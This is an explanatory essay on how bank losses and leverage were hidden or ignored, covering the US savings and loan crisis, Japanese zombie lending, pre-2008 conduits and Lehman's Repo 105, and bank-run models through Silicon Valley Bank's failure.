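In 1980 the United States had about 4,000 federally insured savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, which mostly made fixed-rate home loans. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated them and also controlled their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC). Interest rates then rose sharply, and the rate on new 30-year mortgages passed 18 per cent. In 1981 and 1982 the industry had its worst results since the 1930s, yet Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that depositors' confidence never seriously weakened.

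*The Failure and Survival of Thrifts* (Benston, Carhill and Olasov, 1991) cites two estimates of the hidden loss. Andrew Carron estimated that, at market value, the thrift industry as a whole was insolvent by $17.5 billion at the end of 1980 and by $44.1 billion six months later. Edward Kane estimated that about two-thirds of thrifts were insolvent by the end of 1982, with a combined shortfall of perhaps $109 billion. Benston and his co-authors caution that such figures may be too high. Lenders charged extra on new mortgages because borrowers could refinance if rates fell, so discounting old loans at the new rates could exaggerate the loss.

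Many thrifts were insolvent even before rates peaked. *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts* (DeGennaro and Thomson, 1992) examined 952 thrifts that had failed to meet their capital requirements at the end of 1979. It valued each group of loans and deposits at current interest rates, much as in the worked example, and found that only 55 were solvent.

The number of insolvent thrifts depended heavily on how people measured capital. The table combines counts from Benston and his co-authors and the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* with a market-value estimate from Kane and Yu's *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC* (1994).

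| Measure of capital | Date | Insolvent thrifts |
|---|---|---|
| The Bank Board's own accounting rules | End of 1984 | 71 |
| Generally accepted accounting principles | End of 1984 | 434 |
| Tangible capital, which excludes goodwill | End of 1984 | 695 |
| Estimated market value | End of 1985 | 1,073 |

On the last measure, about a third of the industry was insolvent, although interest rates had fallen a long way by then.

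### Accounting rules that hid the losses

The Bank Board's count was low because it had repeatedly relaxed its rules. FDIC records these changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 1980 | Minimum capital falls from 5 to 4 per cent of insured deposits |
| September 1981 | Thrifts may count as capital certificates that they sell to FSLIC, usually in return for its promissory notes |
| September 1981 | Thrifts that sell loans at a loss because rates have risen may spread the loss over ten years and list the remainder as an asset |
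| January 1982 | Minimum capital falls to 3 per cent |
| July 1982 | Thrifts may write off goodwill over 40 years instead of ten |
| Late 1982 | Thrifts may count a rise in the value of their own premises as capital |

The goodwill rule let a thrift create paper profits by taking over an insolvent one. Suppose the acquiring thrift takes on a loan with a face value of $100,000 and a market value of $80,000, along with $100,000 of deposits. It records the $20,000 gap as an asset called goodwill. The borrower will still repay the full $100,000, so the thrift records the $20,000 discount as income over about ten years, or $2,000 a year. Writing off the goodwill over ten years would cancel this income. Writing it off over 40 years takes only $500 a year from income, leaving a profit of $1,500 a year for the first ten years. Between June 1982 and December 1983, the industry's goodwill grew from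 $7.9 billion to $22 billion, equal to two-thirds of its capital under the Bank Board's rules.

Older rules made the new minimum even weaker. Young thrifts could build up to the full requirement over 20 years, and the calculation used average deposits over the previous five years, so a fast-growing thrift needed little capital. Someone could start a thrift with $2 million and expand it to $1.3 billion in assets within a year.

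Because the Bank Board based enforcement on its own lenient definition of capital, it later had to wait until a thrift was insolvent even by that definition. By late 1984 it had recognised the danger and begun to restrict growth, but the accounts of many of the worst thrifts still showed healthy profits.

### Why insolvent banks take larger risks

In *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, Kane (1987) called the insolvent thrifts "zombies" and blamed Congress as well as FSLIC for leaving them open. He argued more broadly that an insolvent bank's owners have little left to lose, so they benefit from risks that a solvent bank's owners would avoid.

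Suppose a bank owes insured depositors $100 million and has assets worth $90 million. If it invests safely, the owners get nothing and the insurer eventually loses $10 million. The owners might instead put everything into property development, which has a one in four chance of raising the assets to $120 million and a three in four chance of cutting them to $60 million. On average the assets would fall to $75 million, so this is a bad investment. But the owners would have a one in four chance of gaining $20 million, worth $5 million on average, while the insurer's expected loss would triple to $30 million.

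New laws in 1980 and 1982 gave thrifts many more ways to take such risks. Thrifts could offer higher interest to attract deposits from across the country, and lend developers the full appraised value of a project. Congress had also raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. From 1982 to 1985 the industry's assets grew by 56 per cent, more than twice as fast as those of savings banks and commercial banks. Home loans and other mortgages fell from 78 per cent of assets in 1981 to 56 per cent in 1986.

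Losses at insolvent thrifts rose from 1.2 per cent of assets in 1985 to 12 per cent in 1988, according to research that Benston and colleagues review. The group changed from year to year as thrifts recovered, failed or became insolvent, so part of the increase may reflect which thrifts remained in it.

Other evidence for Kane's argument is mixed. One study in the same review compared 202 failed thrifts with similar survivors and found little difference in how fast they grew or what they earned on their assets. Another found that California thrifts with little capital shifted risk to the insurer. Many insolvent thrifts evidently did not gamble, but a minority could still cause large losses.

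Insolvent thrifts also squeezed the profits of well-run thrifts and banks by paying high interest on deposits and charging low interest on loans. This made further insolvencies more likely.

### What did the delay cost?

Brumbaugh (1989) reports that 468 insolvent thrifts with $126 billion in assets were still open at the end of 1986 because their deposit insurer, FSLIC, could not afford to close them. FSLIC had itself become insolvent that year. In 1987 Congress authorized it to raise $10.8 billion, but did not provide taxpayers' money until August 1989, when it abolished FSLIC and set up a new agency to close the thrifts.

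Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* calculates that the 1,043 thrifts the authorities closed between 1986 and 1995 ultimately cost $152.9 billion. Taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the thrift industry paid $29.1 billion.

A national commission estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. Comparing this with the final bill exaggerates the cost of waiting, because the estimate covers 415 thrifts that already had negative tangible capital, while the final bill includes many that were then still solvent by that measure. An insolvent bank's shortfall also grows over time because the bank has to pay interest on money it has already lost. At 10 per cent a year, the shortfall doubles in about seven years even if the bank makes no further bad loans.

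DeGennaro and Thomson made a fairer comparison by following the same 952 thrifts from 1979 to 1992 and converting later costs to 1980 values. They estimate that prompt closure would have cost $8.4 billion. By mid-1992 the authorities had closed 361 of these thrifts directly, at a cost equivalent to $20.3 billion in 1980, about 2.4 times as much. Under the least favourable assumptions about how long the loans had left to run, prompt closure would have cost $14.7 billion, and waiting would have added only 38 per cent. But the $20.3 billion leaves out thrifts that were still open or had merged into others that subsequently failed.

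A Congressional Budget Office study put the extra cost of waiting at up to $66 billion in 1990 dollars for a larger group of thrifts. The study covered only thrifts that the authorities had closed or expected to close. It left out those that recovered, so it may have overstated that cost.

Kane and Yu valued the whole industry annually from 1985 to 1989 and found that the losses did not grow every year. The combined shortfall of the insolvent thrifts rose from $31.8 billion to a peak of $50.7 billion in 1988, but it barely changed in 1987, when more thrifts recovered than became insolvent. The estimates therefore depend on the starting date. They also depend on the return FSLIC should have earned for in effect supplying the thrifts' missing capital. If FSLIC had been due 20 per cent a year from 1986, the amount at stake would have reached $80 billion by 1989.

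### How Japanese banks kept failing borrowers alive

In Japan, banks' losses came mainly from borrowers who could not repay. Many companies had borrowed against land, and share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s. Suppose a company owes 100 million yen and cannot pay 4 million yen of interest. If its bank admits the loan is bad, it must record a loss that may take its capital below the legal minimum. The bank can avoid recording the loss by what economists call evergreening, lending the company another 4 million yen to pay the interest. The bank's accounts then show a sound loan of 104 million yen.

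Peek and Rosengren (2005), in *Unnatural Selection*, looked for evergreening in data from 1993 to 1999 on how much each bank lent to each firm listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Firms in worse financial condition were more likely to receive additional credit, especially when the bank's reported capital was close to the required minimum or when the bank and the firm belonged to the same corporate group. The link to bank capital suggests evergreening, because a bank's own capital should have made little difference if it was simply being patient with promising customers.

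Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, estimated how many firms depended on such support. For each listed firm in sectors such as manufacturing, construction and retail, they calculated the minimum interest a very safe borrower would have paid on the same debts, and counted the firm as a zombie if it paid less. This test might wrongly include a few excellent firms that also paid very low rates, but it does not count a firm as a zombie just for having a bad year. Up to 1993, zombies made up between 5 and 15 per cent of the firms. After 1994 their share was always above 25 per cent, although they held only about 15 per cent of the assets.

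These firms kept workers and customers that healthier competitors could have attracted. In industries where the share of zombies rose more, healthy firms invested less and added fewer jobs. An industry slump could also explain this, since it would create zombies and discourage investment. Caballero and his co-authors therefore compared healthy firms with zombies in the same industry and year. An ordinary slump should hurt the weaker firms most, but healthy firms' investment and hiring fell relative to the zombies' as zombies became more common. The productivity gap between the two groups also widened, as expected if only unusually productive firms could compete with subsidised ones.

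### The case for waiting

American officials had reasons for forbearance. Many thought the insolvencies of the early 1980s were only "on paper", because the loans would regain their value if interest rates fell. In the worked example, a return to 8 per cent would immediately restore the loans' full value. Closing hundreds of thrifts at once could also have alarmed the public and forced the authorities to sell assets at low prices. FSLIC had only $6.3 billion in reserves at the end of 1982, about a quarter of what the closures would have cost.

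Rates did fall, and many traditional thrifts became profitable again in 1983. But most that were already insolvent did not recover. DeGennaro and Thomson describe three studies that followed weak thrifts over several years.

| Thrifts followed | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 222 insolvent at the end of 1982 | 65 solvent by September 1986, of which 25 had capital above 3 per cent of assets |
| 237 insolvent at the end of 1982 | 68 solvent by the end of 1987 |
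| 300 large thrifts with capital below 5 per cent of assets in 1979 | 39 above 5 per cent by the end of 1989 |

The first two studies cover nearly the same thrifts and use ordinary accounting rules. In both, about 29 per cent of the thrifts returned to solvency. Some of these did so by raising new capital, which regulators could have required at the start. The rest did not all fail, because some merged.

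Lower rates helped less than officials had hoped, partly because borrowers can refinance expensive loans when rates fall, while a thrift is stuck with its old loans when rates rise. GAO found that by 1986 high interest rates were no longer the main problem at the thrifts that were still weak. Many had made bad property loans in the meantime. When a thrift did recover, its private owners kept most of the gain, while the insurer paid for the failures.

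Forbearance worked better for savings banks that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured. According to the national commission, this was because the FDIC restricted their growth and made less use of accounting devices. That supports a narrower defence of forbearance, in which regulators give a bank time to recover but stop it from taking larger risks in the meantime. It also suggests that the damage came as much from what insolvent thrifts could do while they stayed open as from the delay itself.

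### Why people who knew did not act

In the pandemic and ozone cases, better data could have led to earlier action, but thrift regulators already knew enough by 1982 to act on a large scale, and they changed the accounting rules in response to the losses. In March 1986, when the thrifts' deposit insurer, FSLIC, had $4.6 billion, Bank Board chairman Edwin Gray told the Senate that dealing with just 218 thrifts could easily cost more than $12 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Confronting the Savings and Loan Industry Crisis*.

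Almost everyone who could have acted had a reason not to. Thrift managers would have lost their jobs, and owners their remaining stake. The Reagan administration firmly opposed spending cash on the problem, and closing thrifts would have increased the federal deficit at once. When the Bank Board tried to restrain fast-growing thrifts, the industry and its allies in Congress resisted. Kane and Yu add that hiding the losses protected the reputations and careers of senior officials. Japanese banks had a similar reason to keep lending, since each new loan postponed a loss they would have had to report.

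Regulators also did not know the full scale of the problem. Until 1987, thrift examiners had no authority to classify loans by how likely borrowers were to repay. In 1989 the government expected the new agency's closures to cost $50 billion. By June 1991, after staff had inspected the thrifts' assets, official estimates ranged from $100 billion to $160 billion. The direct cost was eventually about $83 billion. Forbearance itself caused some of this uncertainty. The Bank Board had relaxed the accounting rules, and pressure from the administration to cut staff had weakened examinations, so losses were harder to detect.

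Kane proposed publishing estimates of the insurer's market value, which would have made it harder for officials to postpone the problem. He also wanted regulators to threaten weak institutions with takeover well before they became insolvent. A 1991 law adopted the second idea, requiring regulators to intervene when a bank's capital falls too low, with a critical limit of 2 per cent of assets. This makes it harder for regulators to ignore reported losses, but it still depends on what banks report. The reported capital of the bank in the worked example would not fall below 2 per cent until about two years after rates rose, when the bank would already be insolvent by $25 million.

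## How were leverage and losses kept out of view before the 2008 crisis?

The American thrifts of the 1980s mainly hid losses they had already made. Before 2008, large banks also made their leverage, the ratio of their assets to their capital, look lower than it was by keeping assets off their balance sheets. A bank with leverage of 20 becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than 5 per cent of their value. In the 2000s, regulators in the United States and Europe generally required a bank to have capital worth about 8 per cent of its ordinary loans.

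### Moving the assets and keeping the risk

A bank could set up a separate company, called a conduit, to buy mortgage securities and other assets that would take three to five years to pay out. The conduit raised the money by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt that usually fell due within 30 days, and it sold new paper to repay the old. The buyers were mainly money market funds, which wanted very safe investments, so the bank guaranteed the paper.

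Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain that a bank's capital requirement depended on the type of guarantee it gave. A credit guarantee obliged the bank to repay the paper whatever happened to the assets, so regulators required as much capital as if the bank owned them. With a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to repay only if the assets were not in default. Regulators saw this as protection against a temporary shortage of buyers and at first required no capital for it. In 2004 American regulators set the requirement at a tenth of the normal level.

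In practice, a liquidity guarantee protected investors almost as well. Contracts typically defined default as a downgrade below investment grade or a rise in missed payments past a set level. Either usually took months, but the paper fell due within weeks, so investors could get their money back from the bank before a default.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of loans. It must hold $800 million of capital against them if they are on its own balance sheet, but only $80 million if they are in a conduit with a liquidity guarantee. If the loans lose 5 per cent of their value, the bank loses $500 million either way, which in the second case is more than six times the capital it had to hold.

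The energy company Enron had used similar vehicles to hide debt, and after it collapsed in 2001, American accounting rules changed to bring conduits onto banks' balance sheets. Banks avoided this by selling outsiders a small note, typically about 0.1 per cent of the conduit's assets, that absorbed the first losses. Citigroup restructured two conduits that had $93 billion of paper and left less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

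The American market for this paper doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. At the start of 2007, the outstanding paper of Citigroup's conduits was about equal to the bank's core capital, and that of ABN Amro's conduits was more than twice the Dutch bank's core capital.

Acharya and colleagues studied 126 large banks from 2000 to 2006 to test whether banks were trying to avoid capital requirements. Banks with less equity relative to their assets made more use of liquidity guarantees. They did not make more use of credit guarantees, which protected investors equally well but saved no capital. Spanish and Portuguese regulators required full capital for conduits, and banks there sponsored none. Conduits earned banks about 0.1 per cent of assets a year, while full capital would have cost about 0.4 per cent.

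### Who bore the losses?

Acharya and colleagues then followed the commercial paper outstanding in July 2007 to the end of 2008. They examined the two main guarantees and two weaker ones. One of the weaker guarantees let the conduit postpone repayment, usually by up to 60 days. The other applied to structured investment vehicles, which also issued longer-term debt without a guarantee.

| Type of guarantee | Paper in July 2007, $ billion | Share in default by end of 2008 |
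|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | 844 | 0% |
| Credit | 204 | 0% |
| Extendible repayment | 243 | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle | 104 | 16.6% |
| All | 1,396 | 2.5% |

If conduit assets lost 5 to 15 per cent of their value, banks and other sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors only $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion. The 5 to 15 per cent range is an assumption, because conduits did not publish their losses. One sponsor, State Street, reported a loss that implies a rate of about 23 per cent.

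### How Lehman's Repo 105 worked

Investment banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which they hand over securities for cash and agree to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat a repo as a loan, so the securities stay on the borrower's balance sheet. Knowledge at Wharton explains that the investment bank Lehman Brothers used an accounting rule called FAS 140 to record some repos as sales. Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, more than an ordinary repo required, and called the deal Repo 105.

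The table shows how this could reduce reported leverage for a firm with $20 billion of capital.

| $ billion | Before | After the "sale" | After repaying other debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and other assets | 340 | 298 | 298 |
| Cash from the deal | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Right to the extra securities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total assets | 340 | 340 | 300 |
| Leverage | 17 | 17 | 15 |

The firm reports its accounts at the third stage. A few days later it borrows $40 billion again and buys back the securities, which returns its leverage to 17.

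Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate Lehman's failure, set out the actual figures in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010). The report uses Lehman's own measure, net leverage, which leaves out some assets such as collateralised lending.

| End of quarter | Removed by Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
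| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, noted that a change of 0.1 in net leverage was usually material, and Repo 105 lowered it by at least 1.7. The deals cost more than ordinary repos, and Valukas found no business purpose for them except improving the accounts. No American law firm would confirm that they were true sales, so Lehman ran them through London under an English legal opinion. Lehman's investors, directors, regulators and rating agencies did not know about the deals. Bart McDade, who became Lehman's president in June 2008, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on" in an email that April.

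Valukas found enough evidence to bring claims against several executives and the auditor over misleading accounts. He did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with the accounting rule.

Repo 105 had little effect on the trend in Lehman's leverage. Reported net leverage fell by 4.0 between November and May, and would have fallen by 3.9 without the deals. The deals hid debt rather than losses, because Lehman mostly used securities that were easy to sell. Its property assets were the bigger problem. Selling some of them cheaply would have suggested that Lehman was overvaluing the rest, or, in a phrase Valukas takes from his interview with Timothy Geithner, had "a lot of air in [its] marks".

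### Why ratings and models were slow to show losses

Banks divided pools of mortgages into slices, and the holders of the lower slices took the first losses. Suppose a pool contains $100 million of mortgages and the top slice is entitled to the first $80 million of repayments. If lenders recover half of what defaulting borrowers owe, 40 per cent of the mortgages must default before the top slice loses anything.

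Now suppose that half the loans will eventually default, but only a tenth have done so after a year. The top slice will lose $5 million, yet its holders have received every payment so far. Valuations based on missed payments, or on a rating the agency has yet to change, show no loss. A buyer who expects the later defaults would already pay less for the slice.

Banks also combined lower slices from many pools into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which they divided again. Rating agencies assumed that the underlying slices would rarely fail together, so they gave the top slices of CDOs, called "super senior", excellent ratings. But a nationwide fall in house prices could wipe out similar slices in many pools at about the same time. The agencies' models were based on data from years when this had not happened, and many CDOs traded too rarely for market prices to show that the ratings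 were wrong.

Some firms did use market prices. *FCIC Final Report Chapter 12*, from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, describes how Goldman Sachs responded to a fall in the ABX index of risky mortgage securities. In December 2006, Goldman marked down its own holdings, began recording daily losses and decided to reduce its exposure.

### From early defaults to September 2008

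| Problem | When it arose | When firms recorded it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling prices of risky mortgage securities | Late 2006 | December 2006 at Goldman | At once, through the ABX index |
| Citigroup's large CDO exposure | Before July 2007 | By autumn 2007, in a report to directors | 4 November 2007 |
| Citigroup's write-downs | From 2007 | Second half of 2007 to end of 2009 | Over the same period, in its results |
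| Lehman's Repo 105 debt | Quarter-ends, including those from November 2007 to May 2008 | Left out of its published balance sheets | March 2010 |

Mortgage defaults rose throughout 2007. In March, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told Congress that the trouble "appears to be contained". On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight asset-backed commercial paper went from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's main rate. By December the market for this paper had shrunk from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion.

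Between July and mid-October, Citigroup said it had cut its exposure to subprime mortgages (loans to risky borrowers) from $24 billion to $13 billion or slightly less. It had left out more than $39 billion of super senior CDOs and related guarantees, according to HousingWire's *SEC charges Citigroup $75m misrepresentation subprime assets*. Directors received a figure of $55 billion, including $16 billion of super senior debt and $27 billion of guarantees, according to a letter from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010). The guarantees required Citigroup to buy CDO paper if other investors would not, much as it had promised to support its conduits. In 2010 Citigroup agreed to pay $75 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had misled investors.

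Citigroup lost $9.8 billion in the last quarter of 2007, and its write-downs passed $130 billion by the end of 2009, according to *Citigroup* (2014). Those figures include losses on other loans and investments, and some of the losses arose later as the economy weakened, so the bank was not just reporting losses from early 2007 late.

In March 2008 lenders abandoned the investment bank Bear Stearns. A banker told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that by then investors thought loans with collateral were hardly safer than loans without it. On the Tuesday before Bear collapsed, the Federal Reserve had announced a new lending programme, but the programme would not start until later that month. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. Investors then withdrew money even from funds that had no direct exposure to Lehman.

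### Debt that nobody investigates

Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020), in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*, argue that short-term debt normally works because nobody has a reason to investigate it. Shareholders benefit from almost any information about a company's prospects. Debt holders receive a fixed amount unless things go badly wrong, so private information is worth less to them. In the paper's model, a bank that needs cash borrows from a buyer, offering a loan it has made as collateral. The buyer can pay to find out whether that loan is good.

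Suppose a loan has a 99 per cent chance of repaying 100 and otherwise repays 60, so it is worth 99.6 on average. A buyer who pays that price without checking breaks even, while one who checks and buys only the good loans at that price gains 0.4 on each. If checking a loan costs 1, it isn't worth doing.

Now suppose public news raises the chance of a bad outcome to 5 per cent. The loan is still worth 98, but a buyer who checks now gains 2 on each good loan, or 1.9 on average. That is more than the cost of checking, so the buyer checks and refuses bad loans. The bank can remove the incentive to check by borrowing less, for example by borrowing 80 and promising to repay 81. The collateral has lost only 1.6 of its value, but the amount the bank can safely borrow has fallen by almost 20. If it still tries to borrow 98, there may be no trade.

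This would explain why markets can be quiet before a crisis, since people produce little information while the debt seems safe. Dang and colleagues also conclude that more transparency can do harm, because imperfect public information may lead some traders to investigate privately and others to fear that they know less. In *Collateral Crises*, Gorton and Ordoñez (2012) add that the danger grows during a credit boom as information about borrowers becomes outdated. In their model, a planner acting for society would produce more information than private lenders do, but would not always remove the risk of a crisis.

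The run on conduits partly fits the theory. Investors withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from a market in which 97.5 per cent of the paper never defaulted, though guarantees protected them more than the quality of the assets did. But investors also distinguished between guarantees. Acharya and colleagues' estimates imply that the amount of paper fell by about a fifth on average where there were liquidity guarantees, and by about 60 per cent where guarantees were weaker. Investors apparently knew who had promised to repay them, even though they knew little about the mortgages. The theory also does not explain why banks with less equity used liquidity guarantees most.

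### What was hidden and what was ignored?

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put more weight on people's conduct. *FCIC Final Report Conclusions* calls the crisis avoidable and blames "human action and inaction". The commission found a breakdown in ethics and a lack of transparency, but also blamed weak regulation and excessive borrowing. It said that blaming greed and hubris alone would be "simplistic", according to CNNMoney's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011). Only its six Democratic members backed these conclusions. The four Republicans dissented, and one dissent called the majority's explanation "too broad", according to KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis, report concludes* (2011).

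Repo 105 was clearly deliberate concealment. Citigroup also did not tell investors about its CDO exposure, which its directors knew about. Other warnings stayed inside the bank. In the draft testimony *Bowen FCIC Testimony*, Bowen (2010) says he repeatedly told Citigroup's managers from 2006 that the bank was buying mortgages that failed its own minimum standards.

Much of the information about conduits was public. Moody's, a rating agency, published annually updated reports on each conduit's sponsor, assets and guarantees. Citigroup described its restructuring in its annual report, and regulators announced the capital exemption. Yet Acharya and colleagues found no relationship between banks' conduit exposure and their share returns from January to July 2007. Over three days in August, the share price of a bank whose conduits' commercial paper equalled its equity fell about 1.1 percentage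 points more than that of a bank with no conduits. Shareholders may have overlooked the guarantees, or known about them and thought the banks would never have to pay.

Concealment and lenders' lack of curiosity could reinforce each other, since a bank can hide more when its lenders see no reason to ask. The two accounts differ most on whether earlier disclosure would have helped. Earlier disclosure might have started a run sooner, but on a smaller market. Paper that commercial banks supported with liquidity guarantees grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007, so a run in 2004 would have threatened little more than half as much.

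## Why can a known weakness turn into a bank run within two days?

The investors who pulled their money out of conduits in 2007 knew little about the mortgages behind them, but Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could have known much more about their bank. Its regulatory filings in early 2023 showed that the losses on its bonds exceeded its capital, yet most depositors left their money there. On 8 March the bank announced that it was selling securities and planned to raise capital, and by the morning of 10 March it had closed.

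### Calm and panic at the same bank

Even a sound bank can suffer a run, as Diamond and Dybvig showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007) explains their model with small numbers, which the teaching notes *Bank Runs* also use.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank, which invests all of it. Each dollar grows to $2 if the investment matures, but is worth only $1 if the bank cashes it in early. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and divides what is left at the end among those who waited.

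| People who withdraw early | Each of them gets | Each person who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.28 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $1.28 | $1.44 |
| 56 | $1.28 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.28 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $1.28 | $0.69 |
| 100 | $1.28 for the first 78, then almost nothing | |

Someone investing alone would get $1 if she needed the money early and $2 if she didn't. The bank pays slightly less on average but more if she needs the money early, which is why people use it.

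A depositor who doesn't need cash yet does better by waiting as long as no more than 56 people withdraw. If depositors like her expect only the 25 who need cash to withdraw, they all wait, and their expectation proves correct. If they expect everyone to withdraw, each should hurry to be among the first 78, and that expectation also proves correct. The bank's investment is equally good in both outcomes, and both are stable because nobody can gain by being the only one to act differently.

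Deposit insurance prevents the run, so in the model the guarantee costs nothing. The bank could also announce that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals, which would leave plenty for those who wait. But that works only if it knows how many people really need cash.

The model does not determine which outcome occurs, so it cannot predict when a panic will start. Diamond later remarked that "even sunspots could cause runs if everyone believed that they did", according to Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics*. Real runs usually follow something that casts doubt on a bank's assets, according to the same article.

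### One critical value

*Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (Goldstein and Pauzner, 2005) changed the model so that it does predict when depositors run. In this version the investment can fail, and its chance of success depends on the bank's health. Each depositor has her own slightly inaccurate estimate of that health, so she can't be sure what the others' estimates are.

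A depositor who thinks the bank is almost certain to fail will withdraw whatever the others do. Someone with a slightly better estimate of the bank's health knows that many others have probably seen worse figures and will withdraw, so she withdraws too, and the next person up reasons in the same way. Similarly, depositors with the best estimates stay whatever the others do, which gives those just below them a reason to stay, and so on down. The two chains of reasoning meet at one critical value, and depositors withdraw if their estimates are below it and stay if they are above.

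A depositor exactly at the critical value has no idea where she ranks among the others. For her, every level of withdrawals between the unavoidable quarter and everyone is equally likely, which makes it possible to calculate the value. Suppose that each dollar invested returns $2 with probability p and otherwise nothing, and that the bank promises $1.05 for early withdrawal. (Diamond's $1.28 is so generous that this calculation would predict a run at any p.) If a share n of depositors withdraws, each person who waits can expect

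2p × (1 − 1.05n)/(1 − n)

until the bank runs out of money at n = 0.95. For depositors who care only about their average payoff, waiting and withdrawing are equally attractive when p is about 66 per cent.

If only the people who needed cash withdrew, patient depositors would gain by waiting at any p above 53 per cent. So when p is 60 per cent, they would all do better if they all stayed, but they run anyway. If their estimates of p are accurate to within half a percentage point, they all stay when p is 67 per cent and all leave when it is 65, although a fall from 90 to 88 would not make any of them leave.

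The critical value rises with the amount the bank promises to depositors who withdraw early. Raising that payment from $1.05 to $1.10 moves the critical value from 66 to 80 per cent, because a run then uses up the bank's money sooner and leaves less for those who wait. Goldstein and Pauzner used this link to study how large the early payment should be.

Their result holds only if depositors are slightly unsure what others know. If everyone sees the same figure, and knows that everyone else has seen it, calm and panic are both possible again over a range of values. A prominent public announcement can nearly create that situation.

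### What 160 years of failures show

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Failing Banks*, tested whether bank failures can be predicted from banks' accounts, which would be impossible if panics struck sound banks at random. They used the balance sheets of 37,361 American banks, of which 5,120 failed. The data cover nationally chartered banks from 1863 to 1941 and all commercial banks from 1959 to 2024. The years before federal deposit insurance began in 1934 are the most useful, because depositors then had a strong reason to run.

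The researchers predicted failures up to a year ahead from each bank's profitability, reliance on expensive borrowing and recent growth, and from the state of the economy. They measured accuracy as the probability that a bank about to fail has a higher risk score than one that isn't. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Their model gave 86 per cent for 1863 to 1934 and 95 per cent for the modern period. Failures that involved runs were about as predictable as the others.

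These scores are more useful for identifying weak banks than for predicting when one will fail. A forecaster who accepted false alarms on about a tenth of the surviving banks would have caught 67 per cent of failures in the early period. But only about 8 banks in 1,000 failed in a typical year, so for every 1,000 banks the forecaster would have flagged about 5 that failed and 99 that didn't.

A run might destroy a weak bank that could have survived, so predictability alone doesn't show that runs were harmless. Correia and colleagues therefore looked at how much receivers, the officials who wind up failed banks, recovered from the banks' assets. Suppose a bank owes $85 for every $100 of assets in its accounts, and the receiver collects $75. If closing the bank destroyed no value, the assets were worth only $75 beforehand and the bank was already insolvent. If closing it destroyed a fifth of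 their value, they had been worth about $94, and the run may have brought down a solvent bank.

The researchers counted a failure as involving a run if the bank lost more than 7.5 per cent of its deposits between its last report and its closure. By that definition, runs on solvent banks explain less than 8 per cent of failures from 1880 to 1934 if closure destroyed no value, and 22 per cent if it destroyed about a fifth. Government examiners at the time blamed runs for less than 2 per cent of failures, but their classifications are missing for 1932 and 1933, when many banks failed. More banks also failed during the Great Depression than one would predict from their accounts, so panic may have done more damage then.

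These figures cover bank failures, so they leave out runs that banks survived. In *Bank Failures*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) review their later work, in which they found more than 4,000 runs in newspaper reports from 1863 to 1934. Strong banks suffered runs too, but rarely failed as a result. They borrowed from other banks, raised money from their owners or put piles of cash on display. In severe panics they stopped paying out until examiners had checked their assets, then reopened. A bank that did this without going into receivership doesn't count as a failure in the data, although its customers might have been unable to withdraw their money for weeks.

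Depositors were also slow to leave weak banks. A year before they collapsed, nearly half of the banks that failed before deposit insurance had an estimated risk above 20 per cent of failing within three years. The attentive depositors in Goldstein and Pauzner's model would have run as soon as they saw such figures. Correia and colleagues infer that many real depositors were "sleepy", so a bank could stay open long after its accounts showed serious trouble.

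### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank served technology and life-science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited money from venture capital investors, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. The bank put most of this money into long-term securities while interest rates were very low.

| Date | Event |
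|---|---|
| 2022 | Interest rates rise, customers start to withdraw deposits, and losses on the securities grow rapidly |
| End of 2022 | Losses on one class of securities exceed $15 billion, against $11.8 billion of tangible common equity |
| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces a sale of securities and a plan to raise capital |
| 9 March | Customers try to withdraw $42 billion |
| 10 March | Managers expect requests for another $100 billion, and California's regulator closes the bank before 9 am |

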